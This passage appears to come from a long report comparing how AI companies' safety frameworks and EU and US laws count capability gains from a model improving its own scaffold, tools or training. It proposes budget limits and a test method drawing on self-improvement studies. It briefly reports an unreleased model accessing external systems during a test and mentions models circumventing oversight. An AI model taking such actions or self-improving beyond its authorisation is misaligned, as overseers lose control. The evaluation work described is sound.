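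OpenAI's framework includes some abilities related to bootstrapping, such as long-range autonomy and autonomous replication and adaptation, in its Research Categories. These are areas that could pose risks of severe harm but do not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for formal tracking. OpenAI is still working on threat models and elicitation methods for them.

These clauses may change because OpenAI was revising the framework in August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run that month while it strengthened safeguards. An unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test. The company still used the existing framework to rate Astra in September.

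Of the three companies' policies, Google's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set the longest compute interval between tests. Google aimed to test its models every time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It dropped both figures in February 2025 and from then on relied on early-warning tests, each with an alert level low enough to flag a model that might reach a threshold before the next round of tests.

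Under the February 2025 version, Google's evaluators try to equip a model with suitable scaffolding and other augmentations, so that they also assess "systems that will likely be produced with the model". This wording is broader than OpenAI's because it covers systems that don't exist yet. It doesn't specify who will produce them, so a natural reading would include a better system that the model is likely to build from itself.

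In September 2025, Google added a rule that later versions of a model need a further risk assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. The rule clearly covers a new version from Google, but it is less clear whether it applies when a customer's agent improves its own scaffold and Google has changed nothing.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Of these policies, Meta's 2025 framework comes closest to counting bootstrapped ability. Its testers prepare a model with the tools and scaffolds currently available to a particular attacker. They also consider "enabling capabilities", such as automated AI research, that might make further enhancements possible. A model's skill at improving AI can therefore affect how Meta assesses its other dangerous abilities, as well as being a concern in itself. The framework gives no method for estimating this effect and no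 limit on how much of it to include.

Microsoft's framework, also from 2025, describes in the most detail what testers should try. They can fine-tune a model on the ability in question, optimise its prompts, connect it to whichever tools help most or use several agents together. Microsoft then extrapolates from the resources its testers used to those of the relevant attackers. The assessment can therefore include subagents, but the testers set everything up, rather than the model.

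Amazon runs "maximal capability evaluations" to find the limits of what its models can do. It promises to retest a released model before any major update that could meaningfully enhance it. A scaffold that the model builds on a customer's computer is not an Amazon update, so the original tests would have to detect any capability the model gains from it.

xAI's August 2025 framework relies on a different kind of measurement. For misuse, xAI's main condition for release is that the system answers fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. This measures how well the safeguards work and gives little information about how capable the model would become if someone removed them and let it improve itself.

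The December 2025 study *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, including how they factor post-training enhancements into capability assessments. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. The scores also cover governance, risk tolerance and other topics, so a low score does not mean that a company tests its models with poor scaffolds.

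### European rules

The European Union has more detailed rules on elicitation than any company discussed here. They are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter is for providers of the most advanced models, which the act classes as posing systemic risk. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

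Signatories to the code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which can include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, scaffolds, tools and changes to the computing power a model uses per task. Testers must be at least as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. They must also test the model as it is expected to be used, for instance with the same tools as the products the company plans to build on it. If a company plans to sell an agent that writes and keeps its own tools, testing a version that cannot do so would fall short of this standard.

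The code requires adequate computing power for testing, including enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, though it doesn't set a budget in money or hours. Bootstrapping tests need all three kinds of run, since a model may take a day to build something and different attempts may produce very different systems.

When signatories to the code decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include an appropriate safety margin. The margin must allow for improvements in capability after the assessment and for the possibility that testers failed to bring out the model's full capabilities. This requirement is much like Anthropic's old buffer, except that the code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

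The code's list of potential sources of systemic risk includes a model's abilities to self-replicate, improve itself or modify the environment in which it runs. Signatories have to consider these abilities, but the elicitation rules don't require testers to let a model improve itself before they measure, say, its skill at cyberattacks. That requirement has to come from the duty to match testing to what attackers could do and how the model is expected to be used.

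A signatory must also update its report on a model if it has reason to believe that its case for acceptable risk no longer holds. Such reasons include material changes in the model's abilities through further post-training, additional tools or more computing per task. It must send an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework, follows the code's sequence of identifying systemic risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. It has risk tiers for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

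European rules also address who is responsible for a modified model. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute. Most fine-tuning uses far less. A new scaffold uses no training compute, so it could transform what a model can do without making whoever built it a provider.

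The AI Act also presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data before release, so when a model produces data for its successor, the computing it uses can count towards the successor's total. But because the total measures computing rather than capability, an improvement that takes little computing adds almost nothing to it, however dangerous the result.

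### American laws

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have addressed bootstrapping directly. It would have required developers to explain how their testing dealt with the possibility that someone could use a model to make post-training modifications or create another model capable of critical harm. Post-training modifications cover a model that writes a scaffold for itself or fine-tunes a copy, and creating another model covers one that builds its successor.

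The bill mainly covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. It treated a fine-tuned version as a new covered model, with its own responsible developer, only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the version counted as a derivative of the original model, and the original developer had to consider the risks it posed.

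In effect, developers would have had to consider improvements costing up to $10 million, whoever made them. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that is ten times the allowance under Anthropic's 1% rule. But Anthropic was deciding which gains to count when it classified a model, while the bill divided responsibility between the company that built the model and the one that changed it.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has no comparable rule. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the law leaves elicitation to them. They must also explain how they decide when a modification to a model is substantial enough to require new disclosures. The developer's own criteria therefore determine whether an agent that has been rewriting its own scaffold for six months requires them.

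SB 53 also requires a developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including a model that circumvents oversight, so a company cannot ignore what its models do before release. A developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises about elicitation, since a late test is easier to prove than an inadequate effort. Anthropic handles the law's requirements in separate compliance documents and keeps the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

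New York's legislature passed a more specific bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It required large developers to describe how they would test whether people could misuse or modify a model, run it with more computing power, combine it with other software or use it to create another frontier model, in ways that increased the risk of critical harm. These tests cover most routes to bootstrapped ability. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to SB 53, so the June text is a better guide to what legislators intended than to what developers now have to do.

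The table compares these texts. Its last column marks any that name work done by the model itself, leaving aside AI research thresholds.

| Text | Gains it covers | Who is assumed to do the work | Limit | Names the model's own work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | Fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and prompts | Not specified | Under 1% of training cost; about $1,000 per attempt at an autonomy task | YES: sample tasks have the model write a scaffold and fine-tune another model |
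| Anthropic, versions 2.0 and 2.1 | Widely accessible enhancements | Realistic attackers | No large custom infrastructure or confidential information | No |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Not specified | Attackers, from people with basic training to expert teams | None for elicitation | No |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Best available scaffolds; fine-tuning if the weights will be public | The relevant adversary | No figure | No |
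| Google, February 2025 | Scaffolds and other augmentations | Not specified | No figure | No |
| Meta, 2025 | Existing tools and scaffolds, plus the effect of enabling capabilities | Attackers | No figure | YES: automated AI research as a source of further gains |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Fine-tuning, prompts, tools and multi-agent setups | Testers standing in for attackers | The attackers' resources | No |
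| Amazon, 2025 | The outer bounds of capability | Testers | No figure | No |
| xAI, 2025 | None specified; the main misuse test measures refusals | Users making restricted requests | None for elicitation | No |
| EU Code of Practice | State-of-the-art elicitation | People who might misuse the model, and expected users | At least their level, plus a safety margin of no fixed size | YES: self-improvement as a source of risk |
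| EU guidelines on modifiers | Modifications that use training compute | Another company | One third of the original training compute | No |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Post-training modifications | Anyone | Fine-tuning becomes a new covered model at 3 × 10²⁵ operations and over $10 million | YES: use of the model to modify models or create new ones |
| SB 53 | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | None | No |
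| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Modification, more computing power and added software | Not specified | None | YES: use of the model to create another frontier model |

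## Setting limits on money, time and outside help

Most policies leave the size of the bootstrapping budget open, and elicitation has no natural stopping point, so the assessor has to set a limit.

The assessor can cap spending at a fixed sum or a share of the model's training cost, or cap calendar time at, say, a day or a month. Alternatively, the assessor can name a kind of attacker, such as a lone graduate student or a criminal gang, and allow whatever that attacker could afford. The assessor also has to decide which outside help the model may use, such as human advice, the public internet and other models. The assessor might also limit the number of rounds of self-improvement, with each round starting from the system the last one produced.

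Most budgets need several of these limits. A $1,000 cap means little unless the budget also specifies whether the model has a day or a year to spend it, and whether it may download somebody else's scaffold.

### Four tests for an arbitrary limit

Every limit involves some judgement, but these questions help to show whether a particular one is arbitrary:

1. Does it track what a real actor could spend?
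2. Does the verdict stay the same when something irrelevant changes? A change is irrelevant if it affects neither the model nor what anyone could do with it.
3. Can an assessor measure it, and would another assessor get the same figure?
4. Does a small change in the limit flip the verdict?

No kind of limit can pass the fourth test for every model, because some models will always fall close to the threshold. An assessor can check a particular verdict by doubling the budget if the model is below the threshold, or halving it if the model is above. One extra run is usually enough, because the bootstrapped score S* never falls as the budget grows. If the verdict flips, the assessor should report that the model is near the threshold. A low score on the doubled budget is still only a lower bound on S*.

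| Kind of limit | Tracks a real actor? | Ignores irrelevant changes? | Measurable? | Effect of a small change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training cost | No | No: it shrinks when training gets cheaper | By the developer, rarely by outsiders | Usually gradual |
| Fixed sum | Yes, if someone chose it with an actor in mind | Mostly, though prices move | Yes, at stated prices | Usually gradual |
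| Calendar time | Only where the actor has a deadline | No: it depends on how many chips the tester has | Yes | Usually gradual |
| A named attacker's resources | Yes | Yes | Only once someone puts figures on them | Depends on the figures |
| Outside information | Public access does; a total ban does not | Not with a live connection | Yes, with a dated copy of the sources | Can be abrupt: one document may be enough |
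| Rounds of self-improvement | Rarely | No: it depends on how one divides up the work | Poorly | Can be abrupt |

### A share of training cost

Anthropic's original 1% rule allowed just under $1 million for a $100 million model, but would have allowed almost $10 million for a $1 billion one. If the attacker were a criminal group with $2 million, the limit would be about half the group's budget for the cheaper model and about five times its budget for the more expensive one.

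Anthropic expected models to raise the risk from non-state attackers first. It defined these as hacker groups, terrorist groups and industrial spies, and excluded about ten groups with the resources or backing of a state. Non-state attackers' budgets don't grow when Anthropic spends more on a training run.

Training budgets have grown quickly enough to make this a practical problem. *Our latest work*, a page of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023. By the third quarter of 2026, the company was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. These figures cover all the company's computing, not one training run. But if its largest run took the same share of spending in both years, the 1% allowance grew about 92-fold.

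The rule also fails when training costs fall. Suppose two companies produce identical weights, but one spends $100 million and the other, using better methods, spends $50 million. Their allowances are about $1 million and $500,000. If the model needs $700,000 of further work to become dangerous, it crosses the threshold at the first company but not at the second, even though a thief would get the same model from either. A company that wastes $20 million on a failed run and books it as a training cost also raises its allowance by $200,000 without changing the model.

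Setting the spending limit as a percentage of training cost has some merits. Large models usually cost more to run and fine-tune, so a fixed sum buys less work from them, and a percentage roughly corrects for this. The full training cost is a useful outer limit, because an attacker who could pay that much might be able to train a comparable model without stealing anything. But neither point is a reason to choose 1% over 0.2% or 5%.

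### What $36 bought

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model could improve on a very small budget. The model was Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The budget was 8 GPU-hours, equivalent to one Nvidia H100 chip running for eight hours, which cost less than $36 at the assumed rental price. The model could learn from its own successes and failures but could not consult a stronger model or any outside source.

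The benchmark was InterCode CTF, a set of puzzles from a security contest for high-school students. In each puzzle, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, for instance by decrypting a file. The researchers removed 10 broken puzzles and divided the other 90 into 54 for practice and 36 for the test. With up to 20 steps per attempt, the agent solved an average of 58% of the test puzzles on its first try.

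They then improved the agent in five ways:

- **Repeated attempts.** The agent starts again from scratch until it finds the flag or runs out of attempts.
- **More steps.** The agent can take more steps before an attempt ends.
- **Prompt refinement.** After a failure, the model reads the record of what it did and writes itself a note with one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. The note goes into the next prompt.
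- **Self-training.** The model attempts the practice puzzles, and the researchers fine-tune it on the 33 attempts that succeeded.
- **Workflow refinement.** The model rewrites the part of its scaffold that controls each step, using the practice scores of earlier versions as a guide.

The researchers' counts of unsolved puzzles give these gains. Some of the runs used much less than the full 8 GPU-hours.

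| Method | When it uses most computing | Average solved, out of 36 | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts (10) | During use | 20.9 → 29.0 | 39% |
| More steps (30, up from 20) | During use | 19.8 → 20.9 | 6% |
| Prompt refinement (10 attempts) | During use | 19.8 → 29.3 | 48% |
| Self-training (5 passes through the data) | Before use | 19.8 → 19.2 | −3% |
| Workflow refinement (2 rounds) | Before use | 19.8 → 22.8 | 15% |

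Wei and colleagues report a best gain of more than 40% over the 58% starting score. The table lists 48% for prompt refinement because those runs started from a slightly lower score. Both figures describe an agent that ended up solving about 81% of the puzzles.

Most of that gain came from trying again. After ten attempts, the agent that wrote itself notes had solved 29.3 puzzles and the agent that started afresh each time had solved 29.0. The note-writing agent never led by as much as one puzzle. Little of the 40% would therefore count as bootstrapped ability, but an assessor who wants to know what an attacker can do with $36 would count all of it.

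The evidence on self-training is mixed. Wei and colleagues found that the model fine-tuned for five passes beat the original across different numbers of attempts. But by their count, it left 0.6 more puzzles unsolved on single attempts, a difference that could easily be chance. Training for ten passes made the model more likely to get stuck repeating itself.

#### Computing before and during use

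How often an attacker can retry depends on the target. Someone who has copied an encrypted file can attack it as often as they like, but a login page may lock them out after a few failures. An attacker with only one attempt can't start again or learn from a failed try, so they have to rely on extra steps or on improvements made beforehand. In this experiment, those gained at most 15%.

Improving the agent before the test also takes a larger share of a small budget. For self-training, the researchers used 1.68 GPU-hours to collect successful attempts, 4.30 to fine-tune the model and 1.12 to run the test. The total was 7.1 GPU-hours, and 84% of it was used before the agent attempted any test puzzles. Workflow refinement took about 2.06 GPU-hours per round, plus 1.33 for the final test. Nine rounds would have taken about 20 GPU-hours, far over budget, and the ninth version did no better than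 the second.

The balance changes when an attacker has many targets. The $36 covered all 36 puzzles, or about $1 each. At that rate, attacking 36,000 similar targets would cost $36,000, whereas a better scaffold costs the same to build however often the attacker uses it. A bootstrapping budget should therefore state how many tasks it must cover and include the cost of running the finished system.

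#### How much weight the result can bear

The $36 does not include the researchers' work. They designed all five methods, gave the model a list of mistakes to avoid when rewriting its scaffold, and found by experiment which format of training data worked best. "No outside help" meant that the model got no further help once the procedure was running. An attacker starting from nothing would have had to spend time or money on that work, though the researchers have since published their code.

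The model was a small one from 2024, and high-school puzzles with an automatic check are about as favourable a setting as possible. On harder puzzles, the model had little ability to build on. When Wei and colleagues raised the limit from 10 steps to 30, the average number solved rose only from 5.1 to 6.8 out of 200 on puzzles from a university contest, and from 2.0 to 2.5 out of 40 on the Cybench benchmark. A newer model might gain more because it can write a better scaffold, or less because it would solve nearly all the easy puzzles at the first attempt, so the 40% figure could be too low or too high for current models.

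The experiment does make a budget of zero hard to defend. The 1% rule would have allowed this work for any model that cost more than $3,600 to train. For a $100 million model, the rule allows $1 million, about 28,000 times what the experiment cost. At the same rental price, that buys roughly 222,000 GPU-hours, or 25 years on a single chip. An assessor is unlikely to try everything a model could do with that much computing, so under a generous allowance they would have to estimate gains from smaller tests.

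Wei and colleagues plotted performance against cost instead of reporting a single score. They recommend increasing the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and publishing evidence that it has. In their one-attempt tests, extra steps stopped helping at 40. In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, a blog post about the study, Wei calls computing power an imperfect but convenient measure of how much an attacker can improve a model. He connects this to American negligence law, where it matters whether a risk was foreseeable. A curve that rises steeply below $36 is better evidence of foreseeability than a single score, because it shows how easily someone could make the dangerous change.

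### A fixed sum when prices fall

A fixed sum avoids the worst problems of a percentage. If the assessor chooses $1,000 because a lone attacker could plausibly find that much, the figure stays the same whether the model cost $50 million or $1 billion to train. Another assessor can check the spending as long as both use the same prices. Those prices should be what an attacker would pay, since a developer with its own data centre may get the same computing for less.

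However, the performance that a fixed sum buys will change. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. At that rate, performance that costs $13,000 this year will cost $1,000 next year, so a cap set between those amounts would cover it next year but not this year.

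The estimate compares successive models. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents. That 725-fold drop is the difference between two models, and o3 itself did not become 725 times cheaper to run. A developer assessing one fixed model therefore shouldn't assume that $1,000 will buy 13 times as much self-improvement from it next year. A fixed model does get cheaper to run as chips and software improve, but Roodman and Bye find that the price of computing falls much more slowly than the price of a given score.

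The 13-fold figure becomes more relevant if the model can spend its budget on other models. It could then use a cheap new model to write training data or act as a subagent, and so benefit from progress made after its own training ended.

A developer can apply the same $1,000 cap to each new model even as prices fall, because an attacker's $1,000 also buys more. Falling prices become a problem when a verdict has to last. Suppose that a company expects the price of computing to halve before its next assessment. If today's verdict is to hold until then for an attacker with $1,000, the company should test with $2,000 now. An open release needs a still larger allowance because nobody can withdraw it.

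No single rate will convert this year's dollars into next year's. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a given score, at 75-fold a year, and that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The rate also depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of 3.23-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 24.5-fold on another. A company can at least record the amount of computing and the date along with the money, because "8 H100 GPU-hours at 2025 prices" will be easier to interpret in 2030 than "$36".

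### Days and rounds

Calendar time is the easiest limit to measure but, by itself, one of the least informative. Wei and colleagues' fine-tuning took 4.30 GPU-hours, or about 16 minutes on the 16 chips they used. A developer with thousands of chips could do far more work in a day than a hobbyist with one, so a time limit also needs a limit on computing.

Time matters most when the actor has a deadline. An attacker may have two weeks before a company repairs a flaw. An agent working inside a developer may have a weekend before anyone reviews its work. In both cases the assessor can use the deadline as the time limit.

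The interval between assessments is another such limit. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers may need a smaller safety buffer if they monitor a model's dangerous abilities after release and respond as they change. By the same reasoning, a company that checks a model every month, and could still restrict it, can set the time limit for bootstrapping at one month, while a company that checks twice a year should set it at six months.

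If a model builds its successor, which then builds another, a limit on the number of rounds would be hard to apply because nobody can count rounds consistently. If a model edits its scaffold 50 times in one session, an assessor could record the same work as one round or 50. Rounds also vary greatly in value. In the prompt-refinement experiment, the second attempt solved five more puzzles on average and the tenth solved 0.2 more.

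A spending cap already rules out an endless series of successors. Recording each round of self-improvement still helps an assessor judge whether gains are levelling off, but limiting the number of rounds makes sense only where somebody controls them. For example, if a company requires a manager's approval before an agent can retrain itself, the assessor can allow one retraining, because a second would need another approval.

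### Attackers and outside help

Basing the budget on a named kind of attacker does best on the first two tests, because it starts from what a real actor could do. It does worst on measurement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives Microsoft a fairly good score, 75%, for matching its elicitation to its attackers. The reviewers deducted points partly because Microsoft doesn't specify what resources it assumes attackers have or how much computing its testers use for fine-tuning.

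"A moderately resourced group" could mean $50,000 to one assessor and $5 million to another. An assessor can avoid this ambiguity by setting specific limits before testing. For a novice, these might be $1,000, four weeks, access to the public internet and no expert help. The figures will be partly guesswork, but stating them lets other people dispute them. If estimates of an attacker's money differ by a factor of ten, the assessor can run the test at both ends of the range.

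Testers often have less time than the attacker they are imitating. When a red team tests a model's safeguards, Shah and colleagues compensate for this by giving the team advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work. An assessor testing for bootstrapping could similarly start the model with the best public scaffold, which saves it weeks of rediscovering known methods.

Wei and colleagues banned outside information because it would blur whether the model or the outside source had created the risk. Their reason makes sense for deciding who is liable for harm, but a total ban is unrealistic for deciding how to protect the public, since almost any attacker can use a search engine.

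With a live internet connection, a model's score may change because somebody has posted a new tool, or because the model finds published answers to the test. Using a dated copy of public sources, with the answers removed, avoids both problems. The assessor can also run the test once without outside information and once with it. If the score goes from 50 to 52, the result hardly depends on what is online, but if it goes from 50 to 80, the assessor should find out which source made the difference.

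Limits on human help need to cover the helper's skill as well as their hours. An engineer who sees why the training run keeps failing can help more in ten minutes than a novice offering encouragement can in ten hours. Assessors can log everything people tell the model and price expert time at what an attacker would have to pay for it. If the attacker couldn't hire an expert at any price, assessors should allow no expert help.

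### One model under three budgets

In this invented example, a company has trained a model for $100 million. The test has 100 tasks and the threshold is 70. The company leaves a safety margin of 6 points, so it does more testing if the model scores from 64 up to 70.

| Budget | What it allows | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | $36, one day, no outside information or human help | 55 | Below the threshold |
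| Novice attacker | $1,000, four weeks, a dated copy of public sources, no expert help | 66 | Too close: test further |
| 1% of training cost | Just under $1 million, six months, public sources, hired engineers | 83 | Above the threshold |

The weights are the same in every row. The assessor doubles or halves each budget. With $72, the model scores 57, so the verdict on the minimal budget stands. With half of the 1% allowance, it scores 80, still above the threshold. But with $2,000, the novice's score rises from 66 to 71, which crosses the threshold. The company would be wrong to announce that a novice could not make the model dangerous, because another $1,000 might be enough.

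The minimal budget is robust but fits almost no real attacker, since a real attacker can search the internet and work for more than a day. The 1% budget is far too large for a novice, but it may suit a decision about protecting the weights from well-funded thieves. Given these results, the company should strengthen its security now and test further around the novice budget before it opens the model to the public.

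The company should also set, before any testing, which budget's score it will use for each decision. If it sees all three scores first, it can pick the budget that gives the verdict it wants.

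## Testing self-written prompts, tools and scaffolds

Once an assessor has set the budgets, the scaffold is the easiest route to test, because the assessor can read every change the model makes to it and restore an earlier version if the model breaks something.

### The basic test

The test has five steps:

1. The assessor gives the model its current scaffold, some practice tasks and a way to score its attempts at them.
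2. The model studies its failures, edits the scaffold and tries the practice tasks again. It repeats this until it decides to stop or the budget runs out.
3. The assessor freezes the best version.
4. The assessor scores the frozen version on tasks that the model has not seen.
5. The assessor scores the original scaffold on the same unseen tasks, with the same amount of computing per task.

Freezing a scaffold requires a complete record of its contents. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues note that the Inspect framework already keeps one as a versioned list of tools, settings and steps.

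*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is close to this test. It used 160 practice tasks and 448 unseen ones, covering web research, office work and general agent tasks. The model that rewrote the scaffold had up to 20 rounds, 1,000 steps and 48 hours. It started from a scaffold with only two tools, one for running shell commands and one for submitting an answer.

In the main experiment, nine models each rewrote this scaffold for a tenth, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which did the tasks. Using the same model for the tasks makes it easy to compare how well the nine improve scaffolds, but the gains are not bootstrapped, because a different model rewrote the scaffold. In a follow-up, GLM-5.2 both rewrote the scaffold and did the tasks, raising its own score from 38.0 to 48.4. That gain is mostly bootstrapped, although the researchers supplied the tools that GLM-5.2 used to analyse its failures.

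Auto-Enhance, a proposed benchmark, would use the same division of labour to look for dangerous gains. One agent receives a second agent, which may be a copy of itself, and tries to raise the second agent's score on an existing test such as CyberSecEval 2. The first agent is scored on how much the second improves. This measures skill at improving agents, which is also relevant to an AI research threshold. For a cyberattack threshold, the assessor should use the runs in which the second agent is a copy of the first. The copy's final score should be compared with the threshold, because an agent that started out very bad can improve a great deal and still be harmless.

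### Why old versions are worth keeping

In step 2, the model proposes a change, tests it, keeps it if it seems useful and repeats. The Self-Taught Optimizer, an early and very simple example from 2023, was a program that used a language model to improve other programs and then its own code. According to *Dalek* (2026), average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) point out in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* that the tests covered only algorithmic problems, such as finding values that satisfy a logical formula.

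If every round starts from the latest version, one bad edit can make all the later rounds worse. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by keeping an archive of every version that could still edit code. In each of 80 rounds, their system picked a version from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That version read the logs of its own tests, chose a feature to add and wrote it into a copy of its code.

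The best agent Zhang and colleagues found had ancestors, at rounds 4 and 56, that scored worse than their own parents. A search that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded those ancestors. When the researchers removed the archive of earlier agents and always edited the latest working version, the system did worse.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* also tested a setup in which only the original agent did the editing. Gains then tapered off early, which suggests that the improved versions were better at making further improvements. If so, a larger budget may produce larger gains than an assessor would expect from a short test. But this is one study, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a review of the field, attributes a large share of the gains from self-evolving agents to better engineering rather than to recursive improvement.

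An archive also suits the bootstrapped score, S*, which depends on the best version a model can build. Huang and colleagues scored the last version instead. They suspect that Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 found good designs early and then damaged them, so the final scores may understate what those models could build. Even so, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max both scored higher on average with 48 hours and 20 rounds than with 24 hours and 10 rounds.

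Which old version a system builds on affects how long preparation takes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which takes into account how all of a version's descendants perform. According to figures in *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the successor needed 512 hours of preparation, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and solved slightly more of the same 60 tasks.

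### The rise from 20% to 50%

The Darwin Gödel Machine raised an agent's score from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet both edited the scaffold and solved the tasks, so this gain counts as bootstrapped. The starting scaffold could run shell commands and view or overwrite whole files. Later versions could show selected lines, replace a single piece of text, make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

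The percentages are right, but they cover only some of the 500 tasks, and the same scores helped decide which versions to build on. Some of the rise may therefore be luck or a close fit to those tasks. To save money, Zhang and colleagues tried each version on 10 tasks, then on another 50 if it could still edit code. Only leading versions that had solved more than 40% went on to a set of 200. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), which reuses the 50-task set, lists 25 tasks from Django and 25 from Sphinx, so an agent could do well in the middle stage by adapting to two projects.

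On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the agent improved less on the full benchmark than on the 50 tasks used in the search. Its score rose by 24 points on those 50 tasks, from 14.0% to 38.0%, and by 16.5 points on the full benchmark, from 14.2% to 30.7%, which is still a large improvement. Some of the improvement from evolving an agent on SWE-bench also carried over to Polyglot, where that agent scored 28.9%, about twice the starting agent's score.

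The starting scaffold was probably poor, since a newer model made no difference to its score. With that model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting scaffold scored 19.0% and the evolved one scored 59.5%. The evolved agent was about as good as the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced. An attacker could have downloaded that public agent instead of paying for a run, which took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, according to Xia and colleagues.

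Robeyns and colleagues ran a similar experiment for about $7,000. Their agent edited itself for 15 rounds, each time starting from the best version so far, and its score rose from 17% to 53% on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Scores varied widely, with the last four versions solving 44%, 27%, 53% and 51% of the tasks. With 50 tasks, the standard error on one score is about 7 points, so the highest of 16 scores is probably partly luck. Scoring the highest-scoring version again on new tasks removes that bias.

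The same agent gained little on difficult mathematics and science questions. o3-mini, one of the models it used, scored 87% and 79% on the two tests by itself, while the full starting agent averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the agent's added reasoning steps interrupted reasoning the model already did well. An assessor should therefore also test the model without a scaffold, since a scaffold can lower its score.

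Both experiments would exceed the $1,000 novice budget from the earlier example. By July 2026, rewriting a scaffold had become much cheaper. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol cost more than $500 per run, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max less than $40 each, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro less than $1. Those figures cover only the model that did the rewriting, so an assessor should add the cost of running the practice tasks, which could involve more than 3,000 attempts over 20 rounds.

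### Tools written during a task

A model can also extend its scaffold while it works. Xia and colleagues started with an agent of about 100 lines of code that could only run shell commands. They told it how to write tools and reminded it after every step to consider whether a new one would help. The agent wrote general tools, such as a file editor that reports when an edit has failed, and specialised ones, such as a reader for an obscure library-catalogue format.

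| Model | Original agent, issues solved | With self-written tools | Average cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04 → $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28 → $0.27 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56 → $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46 → $0.48 |

These scores cover all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The gains are much smaller than the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but they needed no search beforehand and almost no extra money, so they should count even under a very small budget. However, people wrote the reminder, and Xia and colleagues found that the agents needed it to design useful tools.

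After the scaffold is frozen in step 3, the model should still be able to write scripts during the unseen tasks if it could do so in real use. The assessor should delete those scripts between tasks unless the deployed agent would keep them. If scripts carry over, later tasks benefit from work done on earlier ones, and the score depends on task order.

### What a good scaffold leaves to gain

A large gain is easiest to produce when the starting scaffold is bad. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists before-and-after scores that fit this pattern. Three systems that began near 70% on the full SWE-bench Verified gained between 1.4 and 9.4 points, while the two that began at 17% and 20% on subsets of it gained 36 and 30 points. A system at 70% also has less room to improve, so the starting scaffold doesn't explain the whole difference.

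METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) gives a better idea of what professional engineering adds. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR usually measures it with two general scaffolds: ReAct, a simple loop of acting and looking at the result, and Triframe, which compares several possible actions before each step. In February, METR compared both with Claude Code and Codex, the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI sell for programming.

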